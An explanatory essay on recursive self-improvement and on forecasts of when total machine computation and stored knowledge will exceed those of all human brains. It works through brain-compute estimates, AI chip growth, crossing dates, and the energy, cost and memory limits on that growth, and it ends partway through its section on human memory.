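# Recursive self-improvement and the point at which machine knowledge and computation exceed those of human brains

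## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which people or programs use an AI system's abilities to improve AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. Since the 1960s, a number of mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have expected this process to make machines far more intelligent than humans, an event usually called the technological singularity. People often use the same name for a separate forecast, that all the world's machines together will do more computation and hold more knowledge than all living human brains. A crossing is the moment when the machine total for either computation or knowledge overtakes the human total. The two crossings may happen in different decades.

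The forecast is that the computation of all machines will exceed that of all human brains, that the knowledge in machines will exceed the knowledge in human heads, and that human beings will then no longer matter much. The machine totals grow fast because people keep building more and better machines, while the human totals barely grow because brains do not get faster and the population rises slowly. According to the forecast, machines will overtake brains whether or not any AI improves itself recursively, anyone achieves uploading, or worms spread across the world's networks. Uploading means copying a particular brain's structure and function into a computer so that the program behaves as that brain would. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without a person starting each copy.

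### Five premises

The forecast bundles together statements that could be true or false separately:

1. One scale fits both brains and machines, so their totals are comparable.
2. The machine total grows much faster than the human total.
3. That growth lasts until the totals cross.
4. None of this needs recursive self-improvement, uploading or worms.
5. After the crossing, people become marginal.

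If brains and machines can be measured on the same scale, and the machine total grows faster for long enough, it will exceed the human total. The date is uncertain mainly because of doubts about the scale, while doubts about whether it will happen at all are mainly about how long the faster growth can last.

The claim of independence could mean that the totals would cross even if no AI ever improved itself, nobody uploaded a brain and no worm escaped. It could also make the stronger claim that these events would not change the date, which is hard to believe because software that designed much better chips would surely bring the date forward. The forecast needs only the weaker claim, so it is fairer to test that one.

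The statement that people will become marginal does not follow from the other four. A total across all machines includes idle phones, games consoles and servers that only show advertisements, so a larger total need not mean that machines can outthink anybody. The argument from the crossing to human irrelevance also needs to assume that larger totals bring greater ability and that this ability displaces people. "Irrelevance" could mean the loss of earning power, of control over decisions, or of worth, and people can lose one without losing the others. A pensioner earns no wage but still votes, and few would say that a small child matters less because the child decides almost nothing.

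### Where the idea comes from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats this passage as the basic argument for such an explosion. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Later readers tend to remember his proviso that the first one would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

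In Good's argument, one machine is enough to start the intelligence explosion, even if all the world's computers together had only a small fraction of humanity's brainpower.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) identified the singularity with the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and listed four ways to create it: computers that "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He argued that such minds would greatly speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds in even less time.

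Vinge based his date for the singularity on hardware. He observed that the routes through computers, networks and interfaces all depend on better machines, and that hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected writing the software to be slow and full of false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. In his account, the singularity, if it comes, follows the point at which machines exceed the brain in raw power.

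Vinge described how the singularity might fail to arrive, and his scenario bears directly on the claim of independence. If single neurons compute far more than most people believe, he wrote, hardware might begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement requires. In this scenario, the machine total grows only as long as machines can take over part of the work of designing machines. Hardware did not level off on that schedule, but chip designers were by then relying heavily on design software, so the history does not show that growth can continue without such help.

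Whether that help counts as self-improvement depends on the definition. In a September 2008 message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, included computer-aided design of faster computers among the things he might count as self-improvement. Under a definition that broad, the machine total has never grown without self-improvement, so the claim of independence fails. The claim could be true only under a narrower definition, such as one that requires AI to do the improving.

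Mahoney had raised the subject three months earlier, on 15 June 2008, on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, meaning a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and face a test they did not choose, and simulations that feed the agents information on how to improve. If no such model existed even for simple agents, he asked, why believe that humans were close to achieving the real thing? *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a MetaFilter post of 3 June, noted that the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* had just devoted an issue to the singularity, with Robin Hanson on its economics, Vinge on how to spot its approach and John Horgan on why a conscious computer would not come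 soon.

Mahoney set out arguments on both sides. One argument against self-improvement drew on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Peter de Blanc disputed it a week later in a message quoted in *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008). Among the arguments in favour was Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. Mahoney took it to mean that computers would have as much computing power as human brains within a few decades.

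That line can hold even if every argument about self-improvement fails. Taken out of the list and extended from single brains to all brains combined, it becomes a forecast that does not depend on the answer to Mahoney's question. Separating the forecast from self-improvement is consistent with a later mailing-list post, in which Mahoney held that recursive self-improvement in a closed environment is impossible, but that this does not rule out other routes to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

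### Three events that share a name

A date for "the singularity" is only useful if we know which event it refers to. *Technological singularity*, an archived Wikipedia article, reports that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts it for around 2045 and Vinge for some time before 2030, as though both predictions were about the same event. Vinge was predicting the first superhuman intelligence, while Kurzweil measures his singularity against the sum of human brainpower. The term is still used loosely. *Human extinction outlook*, a mailing-list post by Clark (2026), reports that the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, have moved "the Singularity" from late 2027 to mid-2028 or later. None of their dates refers to a worldwide total like Kurzweil's.

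An intelligence explosion, the event Good described, is a feedback process in which each generation of machines designs a more able one. It can happen inside a single laboratory. Chalmers distinguishes it from a speed explosion, in which machines get faster and use the speed to make themselves faster again. He illustrates the speed explosion with a 1996 example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' working time, and machines as able as human researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, when speed would in theory be infinite. Physical limits would stop the process well before then. Chalmers holds that the two explosions are logically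 independent, since a machine may get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse.

A prediction horizon is a limit on what forecasters can foresee. Vinge quotes Stan Ulam, a mathematician, recalling a talk with John von Neumann about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, not superhuman minds, so such a horizon could arrive without an intelligence explosion. Vinge's own version was an "opaque wall" across the future. Science-fiction writers felt it when they tried to write specific stories about what technology might do and found that even their most careful extrapolations soon ended in something unknowable. People have disputed for decades how opaque the wall is. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about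 it with Vinge on the Extropians mailing list, where Hal Finney opened the discussion by asking whether posthumans, the successors of present-day humans, would be understandable at all.

The forecast about totals includes the prediction that people will become marginal after the crossing. Anyone who believes that the crossing is also a horizon, beyond which events cannot be predicted, cannot consistently make that prediction. Vinge recognized this difficulty and said he had only analogies to offer for the period afterwards, chiefly the rise of humankind among the other animals.

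In principle, someone could use inventories of chips and disks to work out afterwards when machine totals passed those of human brains. According to the Wikipedia article, Kurzweil expects the computing power of all computers to exceed that of human brains within a few decades, with superhuman AI appearing "around the same time". The first prediction could come true even if the second failed. The technology writer Kevin Kelly also considers all machines together. His essay *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* proposes that all the computing devices connected online form one superorganism with behaviour of its own. The total capacity of those devices is not enough evidence for this hypothesis, which concerns their collective behaviour.

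The forecast's conclusion about people comes more from the intelligence explosion than from any crossing. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a copy of the 1993 paper that includes its abstract, Vinge wrote that soon after superhuman intelligence "the human era will be ended". The paper covers all three kinds of irrelevance. It describes the loss of earning power as an early symptom of the approaching singularity, with automation taking over increasingly high-level jobs until there is true technological unemployment. The other two losses come with the superhuman minds themselves. In the paper's account, a machine of Good's sort would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and the passing of humankind "from center stage" contradicts deeply held notions of what it is to be someone. The forecast about totals instead ties all three losses to the crossing, so it needs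 a separate argument that larger totals bring greater ability.

### Units

Knowledge is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Storage capacity is also measured in bits, but it differs from learned knowledge, which is the information that a person or system has acquired and can use. A thousand copies of a photograph take up a thousand times the storage of one copy but hold no more knowledge. The gap between storage and knowledge may be as wide in brains. Mahoney's post puts a person's learned knowledge at 10⁹ bits, stored in 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between neurons).

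Computation is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on numbers stored with a fractional part, such as 1.5 × 2.25. Someone who does one of these on paper every ten seconds works at 0.1 FLOP/s. A chip that runs at 10¹² FLOP/s does in one second what would take that person about 317,000 years.

On that measure, the crossing happened long ago. Eight billion people with pencils would manage 800 million FLOP/s, and an ordinary laptop does far more. Nobody takes this to be the crossing that matters, because pencil arithmetic is a tiny part of what a brain does, and one it does badly. So forecasters use a brain-equivalent, the computing speed they assume would match everything one human brain does. If one brain-equivalent is, for illustration, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then a machine running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s counts as a thousand brain-equivalents,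 and all of humanity comes to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The unit measures only computing speed, so a machine rated at a thousand brain-equivalents need not have a mind.

Estimates of how machines compare with brains depend on the task. Hans Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, judged from his work on computer vision that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems. He limited this estimate to functions "for which humans are specially wired", such as seeing, and machines were already far ahead at long multiplication.

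Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If the human total *H* stays roughly constant and the machine total *M* doubles every *T* years, the wait until the crossing is

*T* × log₂(*H* / *M*).

Suppose the machine total is a thousandth of the human total and doubles every two years. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so the machine total catches up in about twenty years. If the true brain-equivalent is ten times larger than assumed, catching up takes another 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years. People who trust the growth trend therefore need not worry much about errors in the brain estimate.

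Uncertainty about the brain's computing power can shift the date at which hardware matches it by decades. Vinge describes an August 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match a brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 10³ of one brain. Another minority suspected that neurons compute so much that the shortfall might be as large as 10¹⁰. These two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings, which would take about 46 years at two years per doubling. If growth stopped during that period, hardware would match the brain under the first estimate but not under the second.

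## How much brains and machines compute, and when the totals cross

The two minorities at the 1992 workshop disagreed by a factor of ten million about how far hardware lagged behind a brain. Later estimates differ by less, but the range is still wide. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold range, is enough to perform the brain's mental tasks, given the right software.

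### Why a brain has no agreed figure

Engineers can give a laptop a FLOP/s rating because they built it to do arithmetic and can count the operations its circuits perform each second. A neuron doesn't do arithmetic, but receives electrical and chemical signals from other neurons through its synapses. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a spike, a short electrical pulse that travels to the next synapses. To estimate a neuron's FLOP/s, a researcher has to work out how many arithmetic operations a program would need to do the neuron's job, which depends on which parts of the biology matter. In simple models, one number per synapse sets how strongly a spike affects the next neuron, so each spike requires only an operation or two per synapse. But neurons also release chemicals that spread through the tissue and alter whole groups of cells, and some pass current directly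 to their neighbours. Glia, the brain cells that support neurons, may take part in the processing too. Nobody knows how much of this a program could leave out and still do the neuron's job.

Experiments have not settled the matter, partly because the tools are poor. Neuroscientists can record spikes from only a limited number of neurons at a time, and cannot record from all the synapses of even one neuron at once. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

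Better tools might not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, which no one can do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting structure but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information, although engineers know exactly how it works.

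There is so little evidence that an expert's estimate of how much the brain computes depends heavily on where they put the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start from the full biological detail and want evidence that a simplification loses nothing important. The two groups can look at the same data and reach estimates that differ by several factors of ten.

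Carlsmith estimated the computing speed that is enough to match a brain, not the minimum required. A program might do the brain's work with less computation, using methods that resemble nothing in biology, so the true minimum could be lower than any estimate based on neurons. He was explicit that his figures do not give a speed uniquely "equivalent" to the brain. The brain-equivalent in the forecast is therefore partly a convention, and a different convention would give a different date.

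### Four ways to estimate it

Carlsmith gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. A rough version multiplies three numbers. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much machine computation the world's energy could support, puts the number of synapses in the human cortex at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. If each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, and modelling each spike takes between 1 and 100 operations, the low values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s and the high values give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The range spans a factor of 10,000 because the uncertainties in the three inputs multiply. Carlsmith saw reasons to go above or below this range, and found the reasons to go below stronger.

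The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work machines can already approximate and scales up the computation they use to the whole brain. If a program running at 10¹³ FLOP/s could replace one hundredth of the brain, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Moravec's early estimate from computer vision used a similar approach. But nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, so a program that recognises objects may do only part of the cortex's work. The retina is better understood, but scaling up from it is risky because it differs from the rest of the brain. Carlsmith took the results for the visual cortex as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells gave higher estimates, which he trusted even less.

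Physics suggests an upper bound on the computation needed to match a brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and at room temperature a joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each arithmetic operation corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, a computer should not need more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to match it. However, the principle applies only to steps that destroy information, and a brain might compute partly by other means. Carlsmith thought the bound would probably hold anyway, and put the chance that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

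His fourth method uses how much information the brain's parts can send each other as evidence of how much they compute. He discussed it only briefly and had not vetted the estimates.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. He warned that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and that his way of finding them may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures. Sharma gives a central value of 10¹⁶ and a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and in one place extends the top to 10¹⁸. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end of Sharma's range. Adding the processing in a neuron's branches before it fires, and then the slower effects of glia and diffusing chemicals, raises the figure by factors of ten.

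### How much all the machines compute

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated the world's computing capacity for 2007 in a 2011 *Science* paper. Borresen and O'Brien (2019), in *An Upper Bound on the Number of Discrete States Possible*, report that this capacity was about equal to that of one human brain, measured by the largest number of nerve impulses the brain can fire in a second. Computing capacity would have to double about 33 times from that level to match the brains of 8.2 billion people.

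Borresen and O'Brien also made their own estimate, multiplying 8.6 × 10¹² neurons by 300 impulses a second to get 2.58 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Their neuron count is a hundred times higher than the one Carlsmith cites, which is about 86 billion (8.6 × 10¹⁰). Correcting this error lowers their estimate to about 2.6 × 10¹³ operations per second.

The best data on the present total come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its *AI Chip Sales* expresses the total in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nvidia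 rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the total capacity was about 4 × 10²² operations per second.

That figure overstates usable computation in some ways. It assumes the peak speed from specification sheets, but working chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Because installation takes months, Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If only 12 million were running, and they reached a third of their peak speed, the total would drop to 8 × 10²¹ operations per second. These are also 8-bit operations, which are much cruder than the arithmetic of scientific computing because an 8-bit number can take only 256 values.

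The forecast is about all machines, but Epoch AI counts only specialised AI chips from five large designers, so the figure is too small in this respect. If five billion phones each ran at 10¹² FLOP/s, they would add 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or an eighth of the AI chips' total. Even if all the other machines matched the AI chips, the crossing would come only one doubling time sooner.

Sharma instead estimated the 2024 total from electricity use. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 47 gigawatts. Dividing by 1.3 removes the share used for cooling and power conversion. Sharma then assumed that between 5% and 30% of the rest went to AI-type computing and that computers performed 10¹² operations per joule, which gives 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of chips tripled during 2025, so its total for the end of 2024 would be about 1.3 × 10²²,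 just above the top of Sharma's range. This is good agreement, given that the two estimates start from quite different data and that one is for peak speed while the other allows for idle time.

The estimates no longer agree when converted to brain-equivalents, because it is uncertain how much a brain computes. Sharma gives about 10⁵ to 10⁷ brain-equivalents for 2024, but the paper's own inputs allow a wider range, from about 2 × 10⁴ (the lowest machine total divided by the highest brain figure, or 1.8 × 10²¹ / 10¹⁷) to about 10⁷ (the highest total divided by the lowest brain figure). The machines of 2024 therefore equalled between about 20,000 and 10 million human brains, far fewer than the world's 8.2 billion.

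### How fast the total grows

The stock of AI chips has grown very fast, though less so lately. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that it grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the stock's capacity in 8-bit operations grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, doubling about every 8.7 months.

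Sales of new chips support the same conclusion. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times a year in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too, because chips from earlier years will become a negligible part of it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

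### The date

The human total in the earlier formula is the number of people, *N*, multiplied by the FLOP/s per brain, *C*, so the wait until the crossing is

*T* = *D* × log₂(*N* × *C* / *S*).

If each of 8.2 billion human brains performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, together they perform 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. That is 820 times a cautious estimate of the starting machine total, *S*, of 10²² FLOP/s. Machines would need about 9.7 doublings to match the brains, so with a doubling time, *D*, of one year, the wait, *T*, is about ten years.

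The last column of the table uses the newer figures of 4 × 10²² operations per second at the end of 2025 and a doubling every 8.7 months.

| FLOP/s per brain | All human brains (FLOP/s) | Wait from 10²², doubling yearly | Crossing date on the newer figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8.2 × 10²² | 3 years | autumn 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 10 years | mid-2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8.2 × 10²⁶ | 16 years | spring 2036 |

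Each factor of ten in *C* adds 3.3 doublings, which take only 2.4 years at 8.7 months each. The ten-thousandfold disagreement over the brain therefore moves the date by less than a decade. Carlsmith thought there was less than a one-in-ten chance that 10²¹ FLOP/s was too low for the brain, and even that figure would put the crossing in about 2046 if growth never slowed. Errors in the machine total matter even less. Starting from 8 × 10²¹, the figure for chips running at a third of peak speed, delays every date by about 20 months.

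At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips could perform about 5 × 10¹² operations per second per person. Machines exceed the total for human brains when that share exceeds what one brain computes. On the lowest brain estimate this is happening about now, if every chip sold is counted at its rated speed, though no effect has been widely noticed. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on course for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. If each is equivalent to one H100, the share per person will be about 5 × 10¹³, still well short of the brain estimate of 10¹⁵.

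In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil predicted when the crossing would happen. He took 10¹⁶ calculations per second as enough for one brain, or 10²⁶ for roughly ten billion people, and expected the world to be adding about that much machine computation every year by the early 2030s. By 2045, his date for the singularity, he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. Going from 4 × 10²² to 10²⁶ takes 11.3 doublings, so at the present rate both the stock of chips and the yearly additions to it would reach his figure in 2034. That is close for a forecast made two decades ago, but it still depends on eight more years of growth at a pace that has already slowed.

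The crossing date depends far more on the doubling time than on the estimate of how much the brain computes. If the doubling time lengthened to two years, the middle case would move from 2031 to about 2041 and the high case from 2036 to about 2054. The third premise, that growth lasts until the totals cross, therefore matters more to the date than anything neuroscientists are likely to discover.

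### Whether there is enough energy

Every operation uses energy, so any estimate of total machine computation implies a certain amount of power. Sharma takes 10¹² operations per joule as a realistic figure for AI computing in 2026, well below what manufacturers advertise, to allow for cooling, moving data and idle time. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the world had AI chips equal to 17.1 million H100s, in data centres using 29.6 gigawatts. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, that is about 1.2 × 10¹² operations per joule. This assumes the chips always run at peak speed, so the real figure must be lower, and Sharma's estimate looks somewhat optimistic.

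At 10¹² operations per joule, matching the computation of all human brains takes 0.08 terawatts (80 gigawatts) if a brain is equivalent to 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is less than three times the power that AI data centres already use. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, it takes about 8 terawatts, more than twice the world's average electricity generation of roughly 3.5 terawatts. At 10¹⁷, it takes 820 terawatts, about 40 times humanity's primary energy use of about 20 terawatts, which includes all the fuel burned in engines, furnaces and power stations. The brains themselves use 0.16 terawatts, at 20 watts each.

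Today's energy could support far more machine computation than people now use, since data centres take only about 0.24% of primary energy. Sharma concludes from this that "physical capacity is not what binds", but the crossing would require much more computation than present use. Sharma's table shows that putting all of today's energy into computing would yield 2 billion brain-equivalents at the central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, a quarter of the number of people alive. At 10¹⁵ per brain, the same energy would support 20 billion. Disagreement over the brain estimate moved the date of the crossing by only a few years, but at today's efficiency it determines whether the world has enough energy for the crossing at all.

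A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, found that energy efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.34 a year. To account for this improvement, the next table applies that rate from the start of 2026 until each of the crossing dates above.

| FLOP/s per brain | Crossing date | Power at today's efficiency | Power at that date's efficiency |
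|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | autumn 2026 | 0.08 TW | 0.07 TW |
| 10¹⁵ | mid-2031 | 8 TW | 1.6 TW |
| 10¹⁷ | spring 2036 | 820 TW | 39 TW |

The middle case now looks conceivable, though it would take nearly half of today's electricity. The high case still needs twice the world's primary energy and will not happen by 2036 on this trend.

This is because efficiency accounts for only part of the growth. If computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and efficiency by a factor of 1.34, power use has to grow by a factor of about 1.9. Nothing as large as a national grid grows that fast for long. Suppose instead that the world devotes at most one terawatt to AI, more than a quarter of its present electricity. Efficiency would then have to improve about eightfold for the middle case and 820-fold for the high case. To meet the dates in the table, it would have to grow by a factor of about 1.5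 a year in the middle case and 1.9 in the high case. At the observed rate of 1.34, the middle case would be delayed until about 2033 and the high case until about 2049.

Sharma works through similar scenarios for 2035, using 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain and rounding the population up to ten billion. If efficiency reaches 10¹³ operations per joule, one brain-equivalent for every person would use about half of the world's primary energy. At 10¹⁴ it would use 5%, and at 10¹⁵ 0.5%. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.34 a year from 2026, it will reach about 1.4 × 10¹³ by 2035, close to the least favourable scenario.

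Some of the past gains will be hard to repeat. Chips became more efficient partly by doing less precise arithmetic. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, performs 5.9 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule on the 64-bit numbers that scientists use, a seventeenth of Sharma's figure for AI work. Designers have since gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and they can't go much lower. According to Sharma, Nvidia's new Rubin chip is not clearly more efficient per operation than the Blackwell chip before it, because its power draw roughly doubled. Nvidia claims efficiency gains for whole racks of Rubin chips, where faster memory and connections waste less energy on moving data.

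Physics leaves much room above that. Landauer's limit of 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule is hundreds of millions of times today's efficiency, although each arithmetic operation involves many erasures. That is enough room for the crossing on any of the brain estimates in the table, but not for Kurzweil's 2045 figure at anything like present energy use. His figure is a billion times 10²⁶, or 10³⁵ operations per second. Even if each operation erased only one bit, the limit implies about 290 terawatts, more than 14 times what humanity uses now. Machines could avoid this only by computing without erasing information or by running very cold.

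### What limits growth in 2026

Official projections for electricity use are much lower than the chip trend implies. The International Energy Agency's main scenario, as Sharma reports it, has all the world's data centres using about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 0.11 terawatts on average. If AI power use grew by a factor of 1.9 each year from 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it alone would reach about 0.8 terawatts by the end of 2030. If the agency is right, and efficiency keeps improving at its usual rate, the machines of 2030 could compute more than all human brains combined only if each brain does the equivalent of less than about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

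The load is also concentrated in the United States, where 72% of global AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If that share held, the middle case would require about 1.2 terawatts there in 2031, more than twice what American power stations now generate on average.

Developers have announced projects on roughly the necessary scale, but these may not be built as planned. Stargate, a venture led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, plans to reach 10 gigawatts by 2029, though reports in 2025 suggested that it was moving partly from building data centres to leasing them. Terafab, a project of Elon Musk's companies, is intended to produce more than a terawatt of AI computing capacity every year, but it had not broken ground when Sharma wrote in May 2026. If Terafab reached that rate, power stations would run short long before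 chips did.

Money may slow growth sooner than power does. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year, and this spending already takes up most of their operating profits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. A few more years of 70% growth would make AI hardware one of the largest items in the world economy, and investors will pay for that only if AI earns much more than it does now.

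The machine total would keep growing even if yearly spending stopped rising, because each year's money would still buy new and better chips. Suppose that spending stays at its 2026 level and that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical rate. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year until then, it reaches about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with 32 million of them added that year. The middle case needs 4.1 billion, which the stock would reach at about the end of 2039 instead of in mid-2031, or somewhat later once old chips start going out of service. Heffernan cites a more recent Epoch AI estimate that a dollar has bought 49% more each year since 2023, and at that rate the date is 2036. A long freeze in spending would therefore delay the middle-case crossing but not prevent it, provided that chips keep improving and there is enough electricity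 to run them.

For now, supply seems to limit the growth of machine computation more than demand does. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Supply depends on a few firms, including the chipmaker TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix, and new factories take years to build.

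Counting operations leaves out memory, which is a separate constraint. However fast a processor is, it sits idle if its data doesn't arrive in time. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation without the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synapses, and so had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. Memory also constrains today's AI. Li's comparison includes a second measure of chip capacity, which takes memory size and speed into account to estimate how many requests from AI agents the chips could serve at once. By that measure, capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, against 2.6 times for raw operations. A Russian news report on the same work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can in theory serve eight times as many requests as an older H200,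 and that the next generation, Rubin, should serve only 2.2 times as many as the GB300. In a test with a real model, the GB300 achieved about half of its theoretical throughput.

If matching a brain takes as much memory as some estimates suggest, machines are much further from matching human brains in memory than in operations. Sharma puts the brain's storage at about 10¹⁵ bytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one brain's worth would take 12,500 of them, whereas a single H100 is rated at twice the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought probably enough to match a brain. At 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could hold about 1,600 brains' worth. Matching all 8.2 billion human brains would take another 22 doublings in memory, but fewer than eight in operations at Carlsmith's figure.

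## How much people know and how much machines hold

Machines lag furthest behind brains in memory if, like Sharma, we estimate that a brain can store up to 10¹⁵ bytes. People have learned far less than their brains could hold, and the world's machines hold more data than everyone alive has learned. The date when machines overtake people in knowledge therefore depends on what we count.

We could count storage capacity, learned knowledge or distinct knowledge, which is what remains after removing duplicates. If two people know that Paris is the capital of France, that counts as two pieces of learned knowledge but one piece of distinct knowledge.

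### Measuring what people remember

Psychologists can measure learned knowledge without knowing how neurons store it. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared the information that went in with the information that came out. He drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes to days later. As Merkle explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), the tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. To correct for guessing, Landauer often subtracted the score of a group that had never seen the material. He then converted the difference to bits and divided by the time people had spent studying.

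Landauer found that people retained close to two bits per second, whatever the material. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day over 70 years would take in about 3 × 10⁹ bits. Landauer also measured how fast people forget, and his various estimates of how much a person remembers were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

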